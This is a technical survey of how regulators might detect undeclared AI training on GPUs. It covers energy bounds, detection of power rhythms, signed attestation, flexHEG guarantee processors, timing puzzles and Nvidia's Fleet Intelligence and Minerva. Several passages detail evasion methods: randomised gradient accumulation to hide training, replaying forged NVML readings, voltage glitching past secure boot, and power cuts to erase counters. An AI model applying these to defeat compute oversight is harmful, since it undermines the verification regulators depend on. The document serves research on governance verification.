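For the A100, the worst-case bound was 1.16, with h at 0.42, so the meter could not rule out more hidden work than the GPU could have done in total in the declared format. The bound can exceed 1 because the hidden work could use 8-bit numbers, which an A100 processes up to twice as fast as the declared 16-bit ones. If the hidden work also had to use 16-bit numbers, as the researchers expect of secret training, the bound would fall to 0.66.

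Even the figure of 1.16 holds only if the verifier has checked the format of the declared work. Without this check, a declared operation could use from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules, a range 17 times as wide.

To measure the energy used by hidden work, the researchers ran a fixed amount of 16-bit work in each 10-second window and varied the amount of 8-bit work added to it. Each added 8-bit operation took about 0.53 picojoules, and they put the lower confidence limit, 0.51, into the formula. Overhead power varied, mainly because a GPU that has just finished heavy work draws more power than a cold one. Allowing for sensor error, the overhead could have been between 60 and 101 W.

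The 1.16 figure assumes that every quantity takes the value most favourable to the operator, and perhaps no real job could achieve all of these values at once. The researchers therefore tested an actual deception. In an honest run, the GPU did the declared work on data that takes a lot of energy to process, then sat idle. In a cheating run, it did the same number of declared operations on data that takes less energy, and used the energy saved for hidden 8-bit work. The most hidden work that passed the energy check was 0.41 of capacity, with h at 0.216. The formula allows up to 0.72 at that level of declared work. The true worst case is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

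Additional checks and assumptions can lower the bound. Each row of this table includes the ones above it:

| Check or assumption | What it changes | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier checks the declared number format | declared cost between 1.10 and 2.19 pJ | 1.16 |
| The verifier repeats the declared work at the same clock speed | uncertainty in declared cost falls to 0.05 pJ | 0.34 |
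| Hidden work costs as much as real language-model work | lowest hidden cost rises from 0.51 to 2.53 pJ | 0.071 |
| The GPU was never cold | uncertainty in overhead falls from 41 to 31 W | 0.059 |

The verifier could repeat the declared work on its own GPU to measure how much power the work should draw with its real data. But it would need to know the operator's clock speed, because a different speed usually means a different voltage. No method of finding the clock speed is ready to deploy, and without one the bound stays at about 1. An antenna near the rack might pick up the clock's frequency, though the researchers have not tested this.

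The remaining uncertainty of 0.05 picojoules is also an assumption, based on differences of 2% to 3% between A100s. With an uncertainty of 0.2, which the researchers suggest for hardware from different makers, the bound would be about 0.54 instead of 0.34.

The last two rows assume limits on what the operator did, and the verifier could not confirm either from the meter. The assumption about language-model work is still reasonable, because 0.51 comes from multiplying zeros, which achieves nothing, while 2.53 comes from running part of a real model, Pythia-6.9B, on ordinary text. With 2.53 in the formula and no repetition of the declared work, the bound is about 0.40. An operator might therefore still be able to hide a lot of useful work.

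If the single-GPU figures applied to 100,000 A100s, hidden work would reach the US reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 90 days at 0.41 of capacity, or about 21 months at 0.059. Kimpson, Baker and Graham do not extend their bound to many GPUs, because an operator could divide the declared work among them in many ways. They also read energy through NVML instead of an external meter, which would include cooling and power-conversion losses. Those losses would probably make the bound looser.

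### Amount and rhythm

Rahman and Tajdari call energy a "fundamental constraint" on hiding training, because training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference. The A100 results weaken this argument even for a verifier who knows the number of tokens. Three 16-bit operations use at most 6.6 picojoules, while a single 32-bit operation can use 19.5. Training in 16-bit could therefore use less energy than inference in 32-bit. A verifier who checked the format would detect this, but energy use would still vary with the data values.

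Energy limits hidden work, but the amount used does not reveal what kind of work was done. The same is true of a whole building. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts. A power company would notice such a load but could not tell from its size that it came from AI.

The timing of power draw provides evidence that total energy does not. A GPU that draws a steady 500 W uses the same energy as one that alternates between 700 W and 300 W every half second, but only the second has a rhythm. POLCA, the cloud study that Rahman and Tajdari cite for their energy argument, is partly evidence about timing. According to *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), it found that operators had only about 3% spare power capacity during training, because all the machines reached their peaks together, compared with about 21% during inference.

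### Following a rhythm that drifts

Kimpson and colleagues tested whether a verifier could detect the rhythm of training from a building's power supply. Companies do not publish such power readings for large AI facilities, so the researchers wrote a program to generate all the readings they used.

In the simulated facility, one large job uses 90% of the peak power, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest. The large job is either training or the inference that the operator has declared. The model of training comes from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*. In it, training completes between 0.5 and 1.5 steps per second, and power falls by about 30% during the pauses, much less than the 80% measured on an H100 in *EasyRider*.

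A real training rhythm does not stay at one frequency. Every step waits for the slowest GPU, so one overheating chip can slow the whole job. Kimpson and colleagues therefore used the Viterbi algorithm, which researchers also use to follow drifting signals in sonar and in searches for gravitational waves. It works as follows:

1. The detector divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
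2. In each frame, it measures the strength of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz (cycles per second) and scores each one by how far it stands out from the rest.
3. It looks for the path through the frames with the highest total score. The path can change frequency, but loses one point for every 0.0625 Hz that it moves between frames.
4. It averages the score over the frames and raises an alarm if the result is above a threshold that only 1% of recordings without the large training job exceed.

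Suppose a rhythm scores 3 points in each of three frames but moves from 0.9375 Hz in the first to 1 Hz in the other two. A path that follows it gets 9 points minus 1 for the move, an average of about 2.7 per frame. If the other frequencies in each frame score zero, a path that stays at 0.9375 Hz averages only 1 point per frame.

The tracker detected every undisguised training recording when the rhythm drifted by 0.4 Hz or less, and 96% when it drifted by 1.5 Hz, the largest drift tested. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% without drift, but only 59% with a drift of 0.1 Hz and 23% with 0.4 Hz.

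The tracker needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, like those in NVML's standard power reading for the H100, detection fell to 32%.

Some large training runs may also be too slow for this tracker, because steps longer than about 3.3 seconds repeat at less than 0.3 Hz, the lowest frequency it searches. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives a range of one to ten seconds per step, and Scher and Thiergart give 6.2 seconds for the largest Llama 3.1 model. The tracker might still pick up faster patterns within each step, but Kimpson and colleagues did not test this. A verifier could search lower frequencies by using longer frames.

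### What it costs to hide the rhythm

Kimpson and colleagues tried eight ways of disguising the schedule, most of which barely affected the tracker. Adding random idle time between steps hid at most 24% of the five-minute recordings, and training then took 159% longer per token.

The most effective method was to vary the amount of work in each step. If a job uses gradient accumulation, the operator can vary at random how many small batches it processes before each update. The steps then have very different lengths and the rhythm largely disappears. The GPUs stay busy, so the job processes as many tokens per second as before. The researchers tested two versions:

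| | Average kept at 8 batches per update | Average raised to about 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute recordings hidden | 73% | 55% |
| Runs caught within an hour | 44% | 68% |
| Runs caught within a day | 87% | 100%, all within six hours |
| Extra training compute | 93% | 267% |

The extra compute is necessary because an update based on more data is less efficient. The researchers use an established approximation:

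progress per update = B ÷ (B + B_noise)

B is the number of small batches in the update. B_noise, about 14 in the experiment, is roughly the number of batches beyond which adding more data stops being worthwhile. With 8 batches, progress is 8 ÷ (8 + 14) = 0.36. With 64, it is 64 ÷ (64 + 14) = 0.82. The larger update uses eight times as much data but makes only 2.3 times as much progress.

Unlike the power readings, the extra compute was actually measured, but only in very small-scale training of a language model with 30 million parameters on 400 million tokens. The better disguise also needed less extra compute, and adjusting the training settings reduced that amount from 93% to 81%. A company training a much larger model might find a schedule that needs even less.

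Kimpson and colleagues combine a full day's 288 five-minute recordings into a running total. They start at 1 and multiply the total after each recording by 1 ÷ (2√p), where p is the share of recordings without the large training job that score at least as high. A recording at exactly the top 1% multiplies the total by 5, one at exactly the top 25% leaves it unchanged, and one with the lowest possible score halves it. The monitor raises an alarm when the total exceeds 1,000. In 2,000 simulated days without the large training job, it raised three alarms.

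The 87% detection rate may overstate how often the tracker would catch a well-informed operator. It is an average over training runs with randomly chosen rhythms, and some rhythms were much easier to hide than others. With the better disguise, the tracker flagged only 1% to 7% of the recordings from runs at about 0.9 to 1.3 steps per second. For 25 of the 200 runs, the evidence did not build up over time, so watching for longer would not have helped. An operator who had a copy of the detector could test different rhythms in advance and choose one that it usually misses.

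### What the simulation leaves out

The inference model is the weakest part of the simulation. Kimpson and colleagues designed it themselves and did not compare it with measurements from a real chatbot service. The alarm threshold depends on this model, so the false alarm rate could be much higher than 1% in practice. A pool of servers that does only prefill, or a job that processes a large collection of documents, might repeat its work regularly enough to look like training. A verifier would have to set the threshold using recordings from the actual facility, made when it was known to be free of undeclared training.

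More elaborate detectors did not solve this problem. The researchers simulated five loads that had a training-like rhythm but did not train a model, including periodic inference requests and a GPU's power controller. Three detectors that combined several measures of the readings classified at least 97% of these recordings as training. The controller is a realistic concern because the researchers had seen power management on a real A100 produce a rhythm of 0.31 to 0.45 Hz.

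A real facility might also have batteries or other equipment that smooths its power use. If this equipment charged during the pauses and discharged during the busy phases, the main meter would record a nearly constant load. The operator would have to buy and maintain the equipment, but training would not slow down. Operators may install it anyway to protect the electricity grid, so its presence would not be evidence of cheating. The verifier could put another meter between the batteries and the GPUs, but this might require working inside the racks.

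If the operator is allowed to do small training runs, the verifier has to detect a training rhythm and also determine which job produced it and how much computation that job did. The A100 results suggest that a power meter alone can give only a rough answer.

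## Designs for readings that the operator cannot forge

A GPU's sensors and counters reveal much more about a job than a building's power meter does, but their readings reach a verifier through software that the operator controls. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) warn in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that anyone with full control of the host machine can reset, forge or suppress the counters on current GPUs.

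The operator of the chatbot GPU could secretly train a model on it and replace the NVML library with a version that returns readings recorded last week, when the GPU was serving the chatbot as usual. Gargiulo and Kulp pointed out that a better classifier would not help. The operator could also invent readings, or withhold a few hours of them and blame a software fault.

A verifier's own probe on the power cable avoids this problem but requires extra equipment for every GPU. The alternative is to protect the read path, which is the chain of circuits, firmware and software that carries a reading from the sensor to the monitor.

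### From the sensor to the verdict

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, and Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe safeguards for most of this path. Suppose an H100 draws 690 W and a regulator's detector needs that figure. The operator could interfere at five points:

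1. A sensor on the circuit board measures the current. The operator could alter the circuit so that it reads low. A sealed enclosure around the board would make the change visible, or disable the chip in response.
2. Firmware, the low-level software built into the device, converts the measurement into watts. With secure boot, the chip runs only firmware that has the manufacturer's cryptographic signature. Rollback protection makes it refuse older signed versions, which may have known flaws.
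3. A security module signs the reading with a private key that never leaves the module. The verifier checks the signature with a matching public key, obtained before the monitoring began. If the operator changes 690 W to 400 W on the way, the check fails.
4. The verifier sends a fresh random number with each request, and the module signs it together with the reading. Last week's reading has a valid signature but the wrong number, so the operator cannot replay it.
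5. The detector turns the readings into a verdict. If it runs on the operator's machine, the operator could swap it for a program that always answers "inference". Attestation lets the verifier check that the approved program is running.

The signature has to be added close to the sensor. If the ordinary driver passed the reading to the security module, the operator could change the number first and get a valid signature on a false reading. O'Gara and colleagues point out more generally that such modules may work perfectly and still produce untrustworthy output if somebody has corrupted the input.

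None of the five safeguards prevents the operator from withholding readings. O'Gara and colleagues propose secure meters that the chip's owner could not reset. These would count much the same things as performance counters, including arithmetic operations, tensor-core use and memory traffic, and store the totals in monotonic counters, which can only increase and keep their value when the power is off. An operator would gain much less by withholding readings, because the next total would still include the missing period. If a signed energy total rose by 16 kilowatt-hours in a day, the GPU drew an average of about 670 W, however many individual readings were missing.

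Preserving such a total through a power cut is hard. Flash memory retains its contents without power, but it is slow to write and wears out, so a chip cannot update it after every operation. O'Gara and colleagues suggest counting in faster memory and copying the total to flash about once an hour. A capacitor would supply enough power for one last copy if the electricity failed. Without the capacitor, an operator could repeatedly cut the power just before each copy and erase nearly an hour of work from the record each time.

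### What current GPUs attest

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs already have several of these safeguards. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of Nvidia's confidential-computing mode, describes how a GPU proves its identity. Nvidia builds a unique secret key into each chip. The chip combines this key with measurements of its firmware to produce a second key, which it uses to sign an attestation report. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates back to Nvidia and compares the measurements in the report with a list of approved values.

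In attestation, a "measurement" is a digital fingerprint of a piece of software, not a physical quantity such as power. The attestation report also identifies the driver and firmware versions. It can therefore show that a genuine H100 started with approved firmware, but it does not verify a power reading that the GPU produces later, such as 690 W.

NVIDIA says the attestation check typically happens once, at start-up. That suits a customer who wants to know that a rented machine is safe before sending it a secret model. A regulator who wants to know what the machine did over the next two months needs signed readings throughout, or at least repeated checks.

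Attestation could still protect the detector. In *C8s* (2026), a design for running groups of programs inside protected virtual machines, the hardware signs a fingerprint that covers the firmware, the operating system and the deployed programs. A verifier could require the operator to run an approved monitor inside such a virtual machine, and could then check the machine's fingerprint. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the protected area can now include several GPUs, with encrypted NVLink traffic between them. In 2025, Petrie and Aarne described an early version that did not work across several machines.

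The confidential-computing mode disables the GPU's performance counters, which removes the most informative readings. The operator can also start the GPU without the approved software. Petrie and Aarne note that protected software makes records harder to falsify but cannot stop a developer from running something else. The verifier therefore also needs evidence that the record has no gaps, since an accurate record of one declared job does not show what the GPU ran at other times.

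### The rules behind the proposals

People who want to regulate AI training often propose limits on computation because computation is easier to define and measure than a model's danger. O'Gara and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act, like the US executive order, has rules that depend on the number of operations used in training. *How to Catch a GPU* explains that a treaty could instead limit processing speed, in operations per second. It also compares eight detailed proposals for international agreements, seven of which include on-site inspectors but only four of which include verification mechanisms on the chip.

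Export controls are another motive. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that US controls have to be very broad to work, which harms American firms. Chips whose location or activity could be verified might make narrower controls possible. O'Gara and colleagues are more cautious. They say that governments might need extremely high confidence in such mechanisms before relaxing existing controls, though the mechanisms could reduce the pressure to extend the controls to more countries.

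### What each proposal would record

The proposals range from simple totals to copies of the model being trained. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) had already listed precise measurement of computation as one way developers could support claims about their work.

Aarne, Fist and Withers developed this into what they call on-chip governance. According to O'Gara and colleagues, a chip in this scheme collects facts about itself in a protected area and signs them with its own key. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which worked on the report with CNAS, says one of its main recommendations is for the White House to set up a group led by the US standards agency NIST to coordinate policy. Another is for the Commerce Department to encourage chip companies to improve security by promising to buy the results.

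O'Gara and colleagues, whose report grew out of a workshop in August 2024, divide the task into three levels. Compute accounting would produce a signed total of the work each chip has done. Workload classification would use the readings to tell AI work from other work, or training from inference. Detailed verification would check properties of the model or its training data. They treat all three as research problems and do not test a design.

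If the operator left some chips out, the total would be too low even if every reporting chip gave an accurate reading. O'Gara and colleagues therefore want chips to prove which other chips they are connected to. One approach is to encrypt the traffic between chips and control who receives the keys. An operator could still get around this by sending data through the host machines, or by training in separate clusters that exchange data less often.

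#### Snapshots of the weights

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that the chip's firmware briefly pause the job at random times and copy the part of the model's weights held in the chip's memory. The operator would keep the copy, and the chip would store only a hash, a short fingerprint that reveals almost nothing about the weights but would no longer match the copy if anyone altered it. The timing has to be random because an operator who knew the schedule could load false weights just before each copy.

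The operator would also have to keep a transcript of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. To explain a hash found on a chip, the operator would have to produce a transcript that leads to weights with the same hash. Inspectors could then check how much computation the run used, what data the model was trained on and whether the model exceeded a limit on some test, which they could not determine from power records.

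Shavit expects a determined government to be able to defeat a chip's security if it has unlimited physical access, so inspectors would examine a random sample of chips for tampering and missing records. Suppose a rule bans training runs above 10²⁵ operations, and a company owns 100,000 H100s. It passes the limit in secret and does the same amount of work again, using 314 of its chips for a year. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, a chip in the secret run has a 95% chance of holding one from the previous 30 days. The chance that a randomly chosen chip holds incriminating evidence is:

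(314 ÷ 100,000) × 0.95 = 0.298%

For a 90% chance of finding at least one such chip, inspectors need to check n chips, where:

1 − (1 − 0.00298)ⁿ = 0.9

This gives about 771 chips over the year, or 63 every 30 days. Shavit estimates that about 230 inspectors could detect a run of this size among 10 million chips worldwide that are each three times as fast as an H100. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

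The estimate depends on knowing where all the chips are, so Shavit proposes tracking them from the factory. It also depends on solving two technical problems. The firmware has to find the weights in memory, even though different programs store them in different places. Inspectors need a way to check a transcript without repeating the whole training run or seeing the company's secrets.

Shavit found no straightforward way for a chip to detect whether it was training a model or doing other work, such as climate modelling, and so would exempt some chips from taking snapshots. A classifier like Rahman and Tajdari's could help decide which chips should take snapshots, if it ran in protected firmware and its false-positive rate was low enough.

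#### A second processor that checks the first

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes flexHEGs, which would put an AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a small guarantee processor. The guarantee processor would read the data and instructions entering and leaving the AI chip, check them against agreed rules and sign the result. Guarantee processors could combine their results to certify, for example, that a model had used fewer than a given number of operations, without revealing the exact figure.

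The strongest version that Petrie and Aarne describe would send all traffic to and from the AI chip through the guarantee processor. The operator could not bypass it without cutting the chip off from the rest of the cluster. A modified network card could serve as this processor because it already handles the data that GPUs exchange between machines. A server's management module would be easier to replace and already has access to power readings, but it is not on the main data path, so an attacker could more easily feed it false data.

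Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the hardware to all leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to fall out of use in the most advanced AI development. Counting from their April 2025 report, both steps would be complete at the end of 2028 at the earliest. Their goal was to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, which explains their interest in parts that companies could add to existing machines.

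Much of this technology did not exist for AI chips when they wrote. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that takes high-resolution power measurements, while *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes flexHEGs as conceptual. The components were at different stages:

| Component | Stage |
|---|---|
| Device keys and attested firmware | on sale in Nvidia's data-centre GPUs |
| Signed records of the software and data used in training | in development at two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab |
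| Power measurement for a guarantee processor | prototype |
| Enclosures that respond to tampering | on sale for small cryptographic devices, not adapted to AI chips |
| Meters that the owner cannot reset, weight snapshots, classifiers in protected hardware | proposed |

### Testing a GPU without trusting it

Monfared and colleagues looked for evidence that would not depend on trusted firmware, counters or attestation. Their verifier gives the GPU a task and measures how long the GPU takes to return a correct answer. If the GPU is also doing hidden work, the two jobs compete for the same parts of the chip and the answer arrives late.

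Three of the tests are puzzles that the GPU solves continuously:

- In the hash puzzle, the GPU tries random inputs until one produces a hash below a set target. Each attempt also needs a block of memory, so the puzzle occupies both the processor and its memory.
- In the squaring puzzle, the GPU repeatedly squares a very large number. Each step needs the result of the last one, so extra cores cannot speed up a single chain. The GPU runs many chains at once.
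- In the matrix puzzle, the GPU multiplies matrices with 32,768 rows and columns on its tensor cores.

Checking a matrix puzzle takes far less work than solving it. To check that A × B = C, the verifier picks a random list of numbers r and compares A × (B × r) with C × r. Monfared and colleagues repeat this five times, which takes roughly 2,000 times less arithmetic than the full multiplication. In the standard version of the method, a wrong answer has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing all five checks.

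The researchers ran the hash and squaring puzzles on an Nvidia T4, a small data-centre GPU, and the matrix puzzle on an H100. Language models running on the same GPU delayed the answers to all three. In the hash and matrix tests, larger models caused longer delays. The squaring puzzle mainly revealed competition for the GPU's ordinary arithmetic units. Its solving times were much more consistent than the hash puzzle's.

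The time needed to solve the hash puzzle varies widely because each solution depends on luck. Solving times follow an exponential distribution, so their standard deviation equals their average. If a puzzle took 10 seconds on average, the verifier would need about 100 solutions, or 17 minutes, to be fairly confident that a GPU had slowed down by 20%.

The fourth test checks the GPU's memory. The verifier fills 60 GB of it with random data, which the operator cannot compress. At unpredictable moments, up to two minutes apart, the verifier requests a hash that requires reading scattered parts of this data. If the operator has moved the data to the host machine to make room for a model, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower link. On an H100, this added more than 350 ms to the response time, and the slow responses were easy to tell from normal ones. Running a 72-billion-parameter model pushed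 some of the data out of the GPU's memory and caused a detectable delay.

#### What the tests cost

Monfared and colleagues measured the burden of the three continuous puzzles over ten minutes while a language model was running. The puzzles noticeably increased the GPU's power use and took up memory. They also slowed the model, because they use the same hardware. A verifier who wanted stronger evidence would have to make the puzzles harder, which would leave less of the GPU for legitimate work.

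The memory test had almost no effect on power or speed, but on an H100 with 80 GB of memory it leaves only 20 GB free. A model with 10 billion parameters in 16-bit format would fill that, leaving no room for users' conversations. The test is therefore poorly suited to a GPU that serves a large chatbot. It would work better on a GPU that the operator has declared idle, because no permitted job would need the memory.

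A slow answer in these tests shows that something else is using the GPU, but not whether it is training, inference or a game. Monfared and colleagues do not set a threshold for a suspicious delay or measure detection and false-positive rates, so their results cannot be compared directly with those of the classifiers.

An operator might also use a second GPU to answer the verifier. Monfared and colleagues propose a check based on small rounding differences between GPU models, but it cannot tell two H100s apart. They consider this acceptable, though it would be a serious gap for a regulator. Testing all declared GPUs at once would make this substitution harder. An 80 GB card cannot hold two 60 GB blocks, so the operator would need undeclared GPUs.

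For the hash and squaring puzzles, software on the host machine measured the response times. A real verifier could not rely on the operator's clock and would have to time the answers from outside, which would add network delays. The memory test looks more promising because its delay remained clear when the researchers ran it remotely.

### Physical tampering

An operator who owns the building can open the machines, and most security features in chips were not designed to withstand physical tampering. For example, an attacker can defeat secure boot by installing altered firmware and briefly disturbing the chip's voltage as it checks the firmware's signature, which can make the check pass. Designers can make this attack harder by having the chip repeat the check several times. Monfared and colleagues cite researchers who cheaply broke confidential computing by intercepting data on its way to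 memory, and note that Nvidia does not claim to protect against advanced physical attacks.

Stealing a chip's private key would be even more useful to an operator, who could then put a valid signature on any false reading.

The protection a chip needs depends on its operator. O'Gara and colleagues adopt three categories of operator from Aarne, Fist and Withers. The first will spend little on cheating and very much wants to avoid discovery. The second will spend heavily but still wants to stay hidden. The third, which is the most difficult to stop, does not mind being caught. Against the first two, tamper evidence such as visible damage may be enough, because inspectors can sample the chips as Shavit suggests. An openly hostile operator would ignore the inspectors, so the chip would have to disable itself.

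Petrie and Aarne suggest several ways to detect a break-in. An enclosure could contain a fine conductive mesh whose electrical properties change when someone cuts it. The chip could also derive its secret key from those properties, so that damage to the mesh would destroy the key even with the power off. IBM and Private Machines sell small cryptographic devices with the highest US government rating for resisting tampering, and nobody has publicly broken the current models. AI chips are harder to enclose because they draw hundreds of watts and need constant cooling, and because technicians have to replace failed parts.

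False alarms could be expensive if an enclosure destroys keys or disables the chip. If each enclosure gave one false alarm every 100 years, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have almost three a day. For a verifier who only needs to know about past work, seals and cameras would be cheaper and much less disruptive. Petrie and Aarne concede that some Cold War seals could apparently be defeated, but think it would be difficult to secretly defeat the seals on a large share of the chips in a data centre.

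### Who controls the monitor

A processor that can read everything on an AI chip is an attractive target, because a flaw in it could expose the model it was supposed to protect. If it can also stop the chip from running, an attacker who took control of it could shut down a data centre. Petrie and colleagues would let guarantee processors block any chip that missed a required firmware update. These updates would be required perhaps every three months, and attackers could target the system that delivers them.

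Supporters of these designs reply that a small, simple processor is easier to secure and inspect than a whole GPU. Petrie and colleagues would also keep the response to tampering separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger that response remotely. A monitor that only reports would be even safer, because an attacker could not use it to stop legitimate work, though somebody else would have to act on its reports.

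Secure boot also gives the manufacturer great power, because only its key can approve new firmware. A regulator in the manufacturer's own country may accept that, but a rival government would have reason to suspect a hidden weakness. Shavit raises the possibility that a manufacturer and an operator could secretly agree to disable the record.

Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the guarantee processor's design and having several governments jointly approve changes. Inspectors could compare randomly chosen chips with the published design under a microscope. Petrie and Aarne also suggest using three processors from different makers and accepting the answer that at least two of them give. They admit that extra processors could give a saboteur more chances to interfere with the chip. Publishing the monitor's design would not reveal the design of the rest of the GPU, so a monitor that relied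 on the GPU's own counters would still depend on the manufacturer.

### Detail and confidentiality

Readings that make detection easier can also reveal secrets. Security researchers have recovered secret data from AMD's protected virtual machines by watching performance counters. A competitor with access to the detailed counters that *Wave* uses to check a model's size could also learn that size.

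In general, each increase in detail helps the verifier and exposes more of the operator's business:

| Record | What a verifier could learn | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy | a rough limit on the amount of work | how busy the service is |
| NVML readings every second | whether the work resembles training | traffic patterns and roughly how much memory the model needs |
| Counters for each kernel | the model's approximate size | parts of its design |
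| Copies of the weights | how the operator trained the model | the model itself |

O'Gara and colleagues worry about governments as well as competitors. They cite the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s with a built-in way for government agencies to listen to calls. Privacy objections and design weaknesses kept it from wide use. They also note that a leak could speed up a race between AI developers, who might copy each other's advances. Military users would have even more to lose from a leak.

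They propose monitoring only the most powerful chips, making the mechanisms open to inspection and sharing data only with the owner's knowledge. Processing the readings on the chip would protect more of the owner's information. A guarantee processor could run the detector itself and release a signed verdict, such as "no training above the limit", while the detailed readings stayed inside the enclosure. Shavit's hashes work in a similar way, because the inspector collects fingerprints of the weights while the operator keeps the weights themselves.

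A verdict is difficult to challenge without the underlying readings, however. If a detector wrongly reported that a GPU running a chatbot was training a model, the operator would need the readings to prove the mistake, and the verifier would need them to judge the explanation. The chip could keep an encrypted record and release only the disputed minutes, but the operator would then have to reveal some confidential data after each false alarm. A high false-positive rate would therefore reduce privacy, even if the detector normally disclosed only its verdicts.

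## Evidence from deployed monitoring systems

Researchers have proposed protected meters and guarantee processors, but these are not in use. Data-centre companies already collect GPU readings on a large scale, mostly for maintenance, and a few products also search hardware readings for attacks. The makers of these products explain in some detail what their software does, but have published much less about how accurate it is.

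### Fleet Intelligence

In May 2026, NVIDIA released Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service for companies that own, run or rent its data-centre GPUs. On each machine, the customer installs an agent, a small program that can read the machine's state but not change its settings. The agent sends readings to NVIDIA's cloud, and the customer sees them on a dashboard, along with alerts about errors and about power or temperature readings that have crossed a threshold.

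The dashboard also shows where each GPU is, which could interest officials who enforce export controls. However, Jacobs points out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the service is voluntary, so an operator with smuggled chips could decline it.

NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* gives a reason for each reading the agent collects. The reasons for the telemetry concern health, performance, capacity and energy accounting, but several of the readings would also suit a misuse detector:

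| Reading | NVIDIA's reason for collecting it | Possible use against misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Activity of the integer units | tuning programs that do a lot of integer arithmetic | a miner could keep these units busy while the tensor cores sit idle |
| Tensor-core activity, split by type of arithmetic | analysing training and inference | narrows down the number format, and so the amount of computation |
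| NVLink traffic in each direction | finding imbalances between GPUs | GPUs that train a model together exchange data regularly |
| CPU power | explaining slow or unstable GPUs | some disguises for training keep the CPU busy |
| Total GPU energy | comparing the energy use of workloads or tenants | sets a rough limit on the work done |

Rahman and Tajdari's nine readings did not include the first four. The energy total is less useful than it looks because it resets to zero whenever someone reloads the GPU's driver, which an operator with administrator rights can do at any time. O'Gara and colleagues' proposed meters would remove this weakness.

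By default, the agent also takes readings too rarely to detect hidden training. NVIDIA's *Configuration* page gives an interval of one minute, so Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would get one reading for every two of its 30-second windows. The operator can shorten the interval to one second, as in Rahman and Tajdari's experiment, but can also switch off whole groups of readings. NVIDIA's example configuration leaves out the profiling counters, which include tensor activity.

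The agent also has an Nvidia service check each GPU's firmware by attestation, and the service returns a pass or a fail. The check runs once a day by default, but the operator can run it more often or turn it off. According to Nvidia, it works only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin GPUs, so H100 owners get the readings without it.

The firmware checks do not cover the agent, which is open-source software running on the operator's machine. In principle, an operator could alter the agent to send invented readings while the GPU still passed every check.

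According to the *Fleet Intelligence* release notes, customers can request an inventory report with Nvidia's digital signature. The signature would show that Nvidia issued the report, but the data in it comes from the agent.

The same release notes describe three bugs that Nvidia has since fixed. The service showed GPUs as working after two kinds of serious error, and it displayed zeros for the error rates on NVLink connections. When NVML could not detect a single GPU, the agent failed to send its initial description of the whole machine. Missing or zero readings can therefore result from bugs in the manufacturer's own software, so a verifier could not treat every gap as an attempt to hide something.

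Customers can also set alerts for low utilisation to find idle GPUs. Secretly mining cryptocurrency on an idle GPU would make such an alert less likely. The release notes list checks for known software vulnerabilities, which do not depend on what the GPU is computing, but no detector for mining, undeclared training or other misuse.

Nvidia released these features without a detection rate or a false-positive rate, even for hardware faults. The announcement quotes the chief scientific officer of Lambda, a cloud company and Nvidia customer, who says that the alerts catch both failures and early warning signs. He does not say how many failures the alerts missed or how many warnings were not followed by a failure.

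### Minerva

The Fleet Intelligence agent collects data about machines, not about the jobs running on them. Minerva, which Nvidia announced on 22 October 2026, combines the two. *NVIDIA launches Minerva to monitor sprawling AI factory GPU fleets* (Rojas, 2026) describes a constantly updated map of GPUs, network cards, switches and cables, together with the jobs that use them. Machine-learning models learn the system's normal behaviour to detect departures from it and predict failures.

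The map should help most with large training runs. Suppose a job on 1,000 GPUs slows down because one is overheating. The other 999 wait for it at every step, so they look less busy than usual. NVIDIA calls this a cascading failure. A tool that checked each GPU separately might raise 1,000 alerts. One that tracked which GPUs belonged to the same job could combine the alerts into a single incident and identify the hot GPU as the likely cause.

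Nvidia describes only maintenance uses for this data, but a cloud provider could also use it to look for misuse. If the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines, listed a GPU as idle while it was drawing 600 W, the provider would have good reason to investigate. Comparing power draw with the scheduler's records would be much less useful to an outside verifier, because an operator hiding a training run would also control those records.

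There is no public evidence yet of how well Nvidia's Minerva works. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA launches Minerva to track faults across AI data centers* (2026) reports that Nvidia gave no measured improvements, test dataset or before-and-after comparison of customers' performance. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Adds Workload Monitoring to Its Minerva AI Factory Platform* (2026) says Nvidia lists the software as a pre-release beta, with no date for general release. NVIDIA's *Minerva* documentation page refers readers to their account team for the user guide. The only current user Nvidia names is the cloud provider IREN, though seven other companies, including IBM and Tesla, plan to deploy it.

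In *GRAAFE*, Molan, Seyedkazemi Ardebili and colleagues propose a system that continuously predicts which nodes of the Marconi100 supercomputer will fail, using a neural network that accounts for each node's position in the room. They consider the main obstacle to be running such models in production. A misuse detector would face the same difficulty and would have far fewer confirmed cases to learn from, because machine failures are much more common than hidden training runs that get caught.

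### Intel's detector for CPUs

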